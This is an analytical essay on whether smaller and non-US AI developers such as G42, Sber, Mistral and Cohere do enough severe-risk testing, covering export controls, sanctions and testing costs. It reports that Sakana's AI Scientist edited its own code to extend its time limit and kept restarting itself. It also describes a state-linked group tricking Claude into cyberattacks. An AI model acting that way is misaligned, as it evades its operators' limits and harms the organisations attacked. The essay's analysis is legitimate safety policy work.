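In late 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company had to choose between American and Chinese partners and was phasing out Chinese hardware. G42's investment fund then sold its Chinese holdings, including shares in ByteDance. In April 2024 Microsoft announced an investment in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies signed a binding agreement on security and responsible AI, backed by the US and Emirati governments.

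In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries, including the UAE, could import. In May the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, which "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The same month the United States and the UAE agreed to build a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE promised stronger protection against the diversion of American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

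Most of the known assurances concern who can own, access or use the hardware. They could cover a technician with ties to Huawei or a Chinese customer renting processors under a false name, but not a chemistry student in Dubai who asks a Jais model how to make a nerve agent. The agreement with Microsoft may cover such requests, since it mentions responsible AI, but the companies have apparently not published its terms.

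The assurances don't seem to extend to models like K2 Think, which is based on Alibaba's Qwen. The US government approved the chips two months after G42 presented the model, although the company had promised to move away from Chinese suppliers. The approval can reasonably be defended, because a downloaded model doesn't give Alibaba access to G42's machines, whereas a supplier of network equipment might have such access. But it suggests that American officials cared much more about where the chips were than about what G42's models could do.

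G42's safety framework goes well beyond protecting hardware and includes tests for dangerous capabilities, which no public licence condition is known to have required. G42 may have written these tests down to look trustworthy in Washington, and the framework's rules on protecting weights from theft suit American interests. But G42 had also promised a framework at the Seoul summit, so the two motives are hard to separate. TII made the same promise under the same chip rules and apparently published no framework, although it may have needed fewer chips.

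The US government used its control over chip exports to get Chinese equipment removed from G42's data centres. It could have used the same power to set further conditions, such as requiring G42 to have outsiders test any large model it trained on the licensed chips before releasing the weights.

### The order to suspend Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the American government used export controls to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's most powerful models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

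Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to get round Fable's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had seen involved only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The government didn't publish the order. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department most likely used a 2018 law that lets it tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but never this broadly.

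The government gradually backed down. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Fable 5 began to return the next day.

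In exchange, Anthropic promised to find and fix security problems itself, tell the government about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove adds that the company said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Export controls can therefore lead to commitments about model safety as well as hardware security. The method was crude, since it cut off hospitals and researchers over a fault that Anthropic considered minor, but the government got promises that it apparently never sought from G42.

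### How rivals used the order

Developers elsewhere quickly used the suspension as a sales argument. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the company had received a "huge number of inbounds" from businesses, and many from governments, according to BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*. In *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, Cohere's chief executive, Gomez (2026), proposed three tests of whether a country's AI is really sovereign: the country should control how the model behaves and when it changes, keep outsiders away from its data, and be able to keep the system running if a supplier shuts down its services.

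These are reasonable tests for a government to use, and Cohere sells products designed to pass them. But a model could pass all three and still help someone grow a dangerous bacterium. Gomez comes closest to discussing safety in his first test, where he mentions misinformation and models that don't share a nation's values.

Mistral's Arthur Mensch had been warning for at least a year that Americans could switch off their models. After the order, he wrote that Mistral existed to keep AI out of centralised control by states or companies, according to The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*. He admitted that Mistral did not yet have the best language models. Mistral sells its models to European governments as a safeguard of their independence, but the same article mentions an Estonian study that ranked its top model around 47th of 60 at filtering Russian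 disinformation.

Many politicians made the same case for independence. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argued instead that it may have reflected a legitimate security concern and wasn't a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. According to Anthropic, the order covered all foreign nationals, wherever they were, which supports his view that it didn't target Europe. The argument for having a second supplier applies whatever the motive, because a hospital that loses its model overnight faces the same disruption either way.

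The argument for sovereign AI can also work against safety. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the former British security minister Tom Tugendhat criticised his country for putting safety before building competitive AI. If governments treat a home-grown model as a matter of national survival, they will find it harder to delay one that fails a test. The order behind the shutdown was meant to prevent misuse of a powerful model, but it gave other countries a reason to build their own as quickly as possible.

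Sber makes a similar offer to countries that can't afford to build their own AI. In June its first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, said the bank was focusing on Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, according to the Atlantic Council. He admitted that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones. A government that accepts the offer should ask Sber for its test results on severe risks, because the government may have few specialists of its own to run such tests.

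### Do sanctions explain the Russian silence?

Sanctions may not explain why Sber and Yandex publish so little about severe risk. Several developers under no sanctions published just as little, and one company under American restrictions was more cooperative than Mistral. The timing does make the explanation plausible, since both companies lost access to Western partners in 2022 and the first safety frameworks appeared in 2023.

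| Developer | Western restrictions | Signed at Seoul | Published a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sber | Full sanctions, chip controls | No | None known |
| Yandex | Sanctions on its bank, chip controls | No | None known |
| Z.ai (China) | On an American export blacklist since January 2025 | Yes | None known |
| G42 | Licences for advanced chips | Yes | Yes |
| TII | Licences for advanced chips | Yes | None known |
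| Mistral | None | Yes | None known |
| LG | None | No | None known |

Mistral and TII are the strongest evidence against the claim. They could hire foreign evaluators, attend summits and get advice from METR, and they had promised to publish a framework, but apparently did not do so by the deadline or for a long time afterwards. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026 despite being on an export blacklist, while Mistral did not respond. Blacklisting is much milder than the sanctions on Sber, so this comparison is more relevant to Yandex than to Sber.

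The numbers also give the claim little support. Of the nine non-Russian developers covered here, five had no framework on METR's list, even if Samsung's on-device framework counts as one. If sanctions made no difference and each Russian company had the same five-in-nine chance of having no framework, both would lack one about 31% of the time. That is far too likely for their lack of frameworks to be good evidence of an effect. The two companies also share a government, a language and a market, which makes it even less surprising that they behave alike.

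Comparing Russian safety practice before and after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine is difficult because almost no company anywhere had a plan for severe risk before then. Sber and Yandex had none, and there is no sign that sanctions ended a serious Russian programme on biological or cyber risks. Both companies kept the 2021 ethics code, and Russian developers added the declaration on generative AI in 2024. They also continued to publish model weights.

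Sanctions may have prevented safety practices from starting. Between 2023 and 2025, developers outside Russia learned from each other's frameworks, hired from the same small group of specialists and faced questions at the same summits. If Yandex had still been a Nasdaq company with a Dutch parent, investors and European officials might have asked why it had no framework. This is probably the strongest argument that sanctions affected safety practice, but it is difficult to test, and Mistral faced all of these pressures without producing a framework.

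Sanctions probably made good safety work more expensive for the Russian companies and removed some of the people who would have asked for it. But sanctions don't explain why Sber released GigaChat 4 without prominently reporting any test for severe risk, since publishing test results with the weights would have required no foreign partner and very little computing power.

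## How market size and distance from the frontier affect safety spending

Sanctions don't stop Sber from testing GigaChat 4 for severe risk. But a developer under no sanctions could still find such tests too expensive, or think its models too weak to need them. Someone defending the smaller developers might argue:

1. Testing a model for severe risk has large fixed costs, which don't depend on how many customers the developer has.
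2. A smaller developer has less revenue to pay those costs.
3. Models behind the leaders add little new danger.
4. Business customers pay for data protection and reliability more than for work on severe risk.
5. So it is reasonable for a smaller developer to spend little on severe risk.

The claims about costs and customers could explain low safety spending without justifying it, since a developer that finds safety work expensive can still release a dangerous model. Low spending would be reasonable only if these models add little danger, so the argument depends mostly on that claim.

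### What the developers earn

The table's Mistral figures come from Deutscher (2026), *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*. The Cohere figures come from BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR*, which relies on a memo to investors, and from Dina (2026), *‘Frontier fatalism’: Cohere Series E targets C$7bn at a C$35.7bn value*. Naver and Sber publish annual results.

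| Developer | Revenue or profit | Recent funding |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Revenue of $80 million a month by the end of 2026 (forecast) | €3 billion in September 2026 |
| Cohere | Recurring revenue of $240 million a year in 2025 | Up to $5 billion; first part completed in October 2026 |
| Naver | Revenue of about 12 trillion won ($8.5 billion) in 2025 | Pays for AI from its other businesses |
| Sber | Net profit of about 1.7 trillion roubles ($20 billion) in 2025 | Pays for AI from its other businesses |
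| G42 | Not public | $1.5 billion from Microsoft in 2024 |

Cohere's revenue has grown a lot since then. The company says it rose more than 165% in the year to September 2026, which probably puts it around $400 million.

None of the five seems to publish a safety budget or the number of people who work on severe risk. The closest figure is for Naver's former Future AI Center, which had about 100 staff and was also responsible for making Naver's AI more capable.

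Naver and Sber can afford safety tests. Sber made more than $2 million an hour in 2025. Its managers may still judge GigaChat by what it earns rather than by what the whole bank earns, and a safety test could look expensive by that measure. But that is a decision about priorities and has little to do with the size of the company's market.

### What testing costs

Developers have three main ways to test whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). They can run automated tests, hire experts to red-team the model, or run trials that measure how much the model helps human volunteers.

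Automated tests are cheap. *SecProbe* (2026), which tests coding agents on security flaws, has a budget of about $5,000 for running 353 tasks on nine models with two agent programs, or about 80 cents per attempt. Creating a new task costs 64 cents. The experiments for *ORBIT* (2026), on the safety and security of groups of agents, cost about $8,000, including runs omitted from the paper.

Evaluations cost more when the tasks are long. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) argues that cost now affects who can evaluate AI. One of its examples is the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), whose researchers spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models. Running a single model through one benchmark, GAIA, can cost $2,829. These sums matter to a university department but are small for Mistral, which will take in $40,000 every 22 minutes if it meets its revenue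 forecast.

Specialists cost more than computing. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated how much the strictest draft of the AI Act would have added to the cost of a model. It assumed five extra staff for at least three months, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system.

| Training compute (operations) | Investment in the model | Added cost | Share of investment |
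|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The investment rises 33-fold from the top row to the bottom, but the added cost less than doubles. So the defenders are right that the costs are mostly fixed. It is more doubtful that the costs are large, since even the smallest model's developer would have paid less than €1 million.

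The real cost of good testing is probably higher. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, and it counted only work that developers weren't already doing. Its list doesn't include a trial with volunteers, and nobody seems to have published the price of one. According to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, the only comment on cost in the EU's Code of Practice is that assessing and reducing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

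Hiring may be harder for a small developer than paying for the tests. The Future Society took its top salary figure, €424,906 a year, from an Anthropic job advertisement. A company in Toronto or Paris that wants to hire the same red-teamer has to compete with that offer.

### The same bill at a small and a large developer

Suppose a proper testing programme costs $5 million a year: $3 million for eight specialists, $1 million for a trial with volunteers, and $1 million for outside red-teamers and computing.

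| Developer | Yearly revenue | Programme's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Small, with Cohere's revenue in 2025 | $240 million | 2.1% |
| Medium, with Mistral's forecast revenue | $960 million | 0.5% |
| Large (invented) | $30 billion | 0.02% |

The small developer spends 2 per cent of its revenue on safety, 125 times the large developer's share. That is a sacrifice for a company trying to grow, since its managers could assign the eight specialists to other work.

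But revenue is a poor measure of what these companies can afford, because they rely largely on investors' money. A year of the programme would cost 0.1% of the $5 billion that Cohere hopes to raise. Cohere also plans to spend about $1.2 billion on computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030, enough to pay for the programme for about 240 years. The fixed-cost argument is much stronger for a university group or a start-up with twenty staff than for Mistral or Cohere.

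### Do bigger companies write better frameworks?

Judging by SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks, company size does not determine safety work. The five companies worth more than a trillion dollars (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia) average 19%, and so do the other seven. G42 ranks above Google DeepMind. Magic, an American coding start-up that had hardly any revenue and at most a few dozen staff when it published its framework, scored 11%, slightly more than Naver.

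This result depends on classifying OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the two highest scores, as small companies. If they count as large, the large companies average 23% and the other five average 14%.

The twelve documents are also a selective sample, because they come only from companies that published a framework. Stelling and colleagues name six that promised one at Seoul and didn't publish it: Mistral, TII, Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI and Inflection AI. All six are far smaller than Google or Amazon. Size may therefore have more effect on whether a company writes a framework than on how good the framework is.

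The scoring method may also hide some of the advantage of size. Stelling and colleagues left out model cards and research papers, partly because companies publish such different numbers of them, which could favour the larger ones. This makes comparing frameworks fairer, but money is probably more useful for running tests and publishing the results than for writing a policy. A study of spending would need budgets and staff numbers, which the companies don't disclose.

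### Does being behind make a model safe?

How dangerous a model is depends on what it can do, not on how far its developer is behind the leaders. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. A developer eighteen months behind Anthropic would reach the same level in November 2026. Its model would be weaker than Anthropic's newest ones by then, but it could help someone make such weapons as much as Opus 4 could have.

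*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked Claude into attacking about thirty organisations, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few attacks succeeded, and people had to check Claude's findings because it sometimes invented them.

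Large 4 is probably at least as good at this kind of work as the model the spies used. Sber measured it at 78% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released the month it detected the campaign, scored about 43% in a comparison Google published that November. The two tests may have used different agent programs, but the gap is wide.

Mistral also reports that Large 4 solves 93% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. When researchers introduced Cybench in August 2024, the best model solved 17.5%.

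A developer's average distance from the leaders can be misleading. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside audits for developers of frontier models, which it defines as models no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. This definition is broader than most, but it could still exclude a model that is two years behind on average and nearly as good as the leaders at hacking.

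Company size is also a poor cut-off for regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that rules based on a developer's size could miss important companies, citing DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential and potentially risky model. It adds that even OpenAI and Anthropic may count as small by number of employees.

Still, being behind does reduce the danger for now. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the British and American institutes' tests of Moonshot's open model, Kimi K3. The best closed models used an average of 20 out of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, to take full control of the target program. Kimi K3 did so with none. On a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while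 the best models did so six or seven times.

A success rate of one in ten is less reassuring when attempts are cheap. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that a full attempt at a similar simulated attack cost about £65. If Kimi K3's attempts cost the same, an attacker would spend about £650 on average for one success. Real networks are harder to attack because defenders may notice failed attempts, and the Centre found that current models' attacks are fairly easy to detect. But an attacker can choose a badly defended network.

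### "Attackers already have something better"

Defenders of smaller developers can argue, as supporters of open weights do, that better models are already available. On this view, a new model should be judged by its marginal uplift, or how much it adds to what a person could already do. If Kimi K3 is free to download, a slightly weaker model from Seoul or Abu Dhabi adds almost nothing.

Kimi K3's test results support this reply. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the ability to break into a weakly defended company network from start to finish is no longer limited to a few closed models.

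Mistral would find it hard to argue that Large 4 adds little to what hackers can already do. It says the model scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test that several leading closed models refuse to do, which involves reproducing and fixing software flaws. An attacker could use jailbreaks to get round those refusals, but downloading Large 4 would be easier. However, Mistral claims a wide lead in cybersecurity only over open models from outside China, so an attacker willing to use a Chinese model may gain little from Large 4.

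Every developer can also excuse low safety spending by pointing to another developer's models. Moonshot can point to Z.ai, Mistral to Moonshot and Naver to Mistral, while the models that anyone can download keep improving. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry over time.

The reply is also a factual claim that a developer can check. It could run its own model and the best free model through the same hacking tasks, with the same agent program, and publish both results. At the prices in *SecProbe*, an automated version would cost a few hundred dollars, so a developer that relies on being behind the leaders but won't run the test isn't taking its own argument very seriously.

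The argument also holds only while these companies are behind, and they are raising money to catch up. Dina (2026), in *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation*, reported that Mistral was building a rival to Anthropic's Mythos. If it succeeds, stronger models may no longer be freely available, and Mistral will need tests and thresholds, which take time to prepare.

### What business customers pay for

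The claim about customers fits how these companies sell their products. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* promises customers control over their data, models, computing and finished systems, but doesn't mention severe risk. Cohere has hired its first chief information security officer, Jaya Baloo, and proposes to buy the security company AISLE. Cohere's 300 customers include two of Canada's largest banks, which would suffer much more if someone stole their clients' records than if a stranger used a Cohere model to plan a poisoning.

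Some customers may even pay for fewer safeguards, since Mistral advertises Large 4's willingness to work on attacks.

This evidence is limited because it shows what sellers advertise, and nobody seems to have measured what buyers would pay for. Large customers also have a selfish reason to care about one severe risk, that a carelessly released model could help hackers attack them. Mistral's clients include the bank HSBC and the aircraft maker Airbus, both attractive targets. One company gains little by asking its supplier for better tests, since its competitors would share the benefit, but a group of banks could ask for the same tests in all their contracts.

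Governments could also ask for safety commitments when they invest in developers. Canada has agreed to invest up to $1.14 billion in Cohere, and the commitments reported so far in return are that the company will keep its headquarters in Canada and build computing infrastructure there. Promising to publish a dangerous-capability evaluation would have cost Cohere little by comparison.

### Sarvam, Sakana AI and SEA-LION

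Cost and distance from the frontier are better excuses for low safety spending at even smaller national developers, such as Sarvam in India, Sakana AI in Japan and AI Singapore, the publicly funded programme that develops the SEA-LION models. None of the three signed the Seoul commitments or appears on METR's list of safety frameworks, but all have published something about safety.

Sarvam, which the Indian government chose in 2025 to build a national model, released models with 30 and 105 billion parameters in early 2026. It described training them to handle general risks and risks specific to India, and using automated red-teaming to find jailbreaks to train them on. It doesn't appear to have published a test of whether the models would help someone with weapons, and the larger one is big enough that someone should run such a test.

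Sakana AI is better known for research on automating science than for large models. Its 2024 paper on the AI Scientist, a system that plans and runs machine-learning experiments, reported that the system tried to edit the code to extend its time limit when experiments took too long. In another run, it kept restarting itself until a person had to step in. Sakana AI recommended running such systems in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can do little damage. The incidents were minor, but they are early examples of the kind of behaviour that could lead to loss of control, and a small company reported them publicly at almost no cost.

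SEA-LION's developers adapt other companies' open models, such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, to the languages of Southeast Asia. Several of its model cards warn that the project has not given the models safety training and that users should do their own. The warning is honest, but it leaves that work to people who are probably less able to do it, such as a small business in Jakarta building a customer-service bot. Researchers connected with the project have also published SEA-SafeguardBench, which tests whether safety filters work in the region's languages, something developers in California are unlikely to do as well.

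### Cheaper ways to test

A small developer can start with public tests, such as Cybench and WMDP (a set of questions on biological, chemical and cyber knowledge), instead of inventing its own. If it adapts someone else's model, it can run the same tests before and after the extra training. If SEA-LION's developers found that a version of Gemma refused fewer dangerous requests after training on Thai text, they could fix the problem before release or at least describe it in the model card.

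Developers can also use other companies' safeguards, such as Mistral's Shieldstral filter, although a developer working in Tamil or Khmer would have to check how well it works in that language.

Public institutes can take over the tests that need rare expertise. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 one week after Moonshot put the model online. If an institute did the same for each new model from Sarvam or Cohere, the developer would mainly have to provide access and wait for the result.

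Developers would save the most by jointly running trials with volunteers. Each trial compares a group using the model with a group using only the internet, so five developers running separate trials would need ten groups. In a joint trial, they could share one internet-only group and would need six. They could also share the laboratory, the supervisors and the experts who judge the results.

Reusing another developer's results is harder. A company that wants to use the EU Code's exemption for models as safe as one that has already passed has to compare the two models' benchmark results and features such as architecture. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company usually knows these details only for its own models. Open weights could let other companies make the comparison, because anyone can examine them. A developer that adapted an evaluated open model would still have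 to show that its own training hadn't made the model more dangerous.
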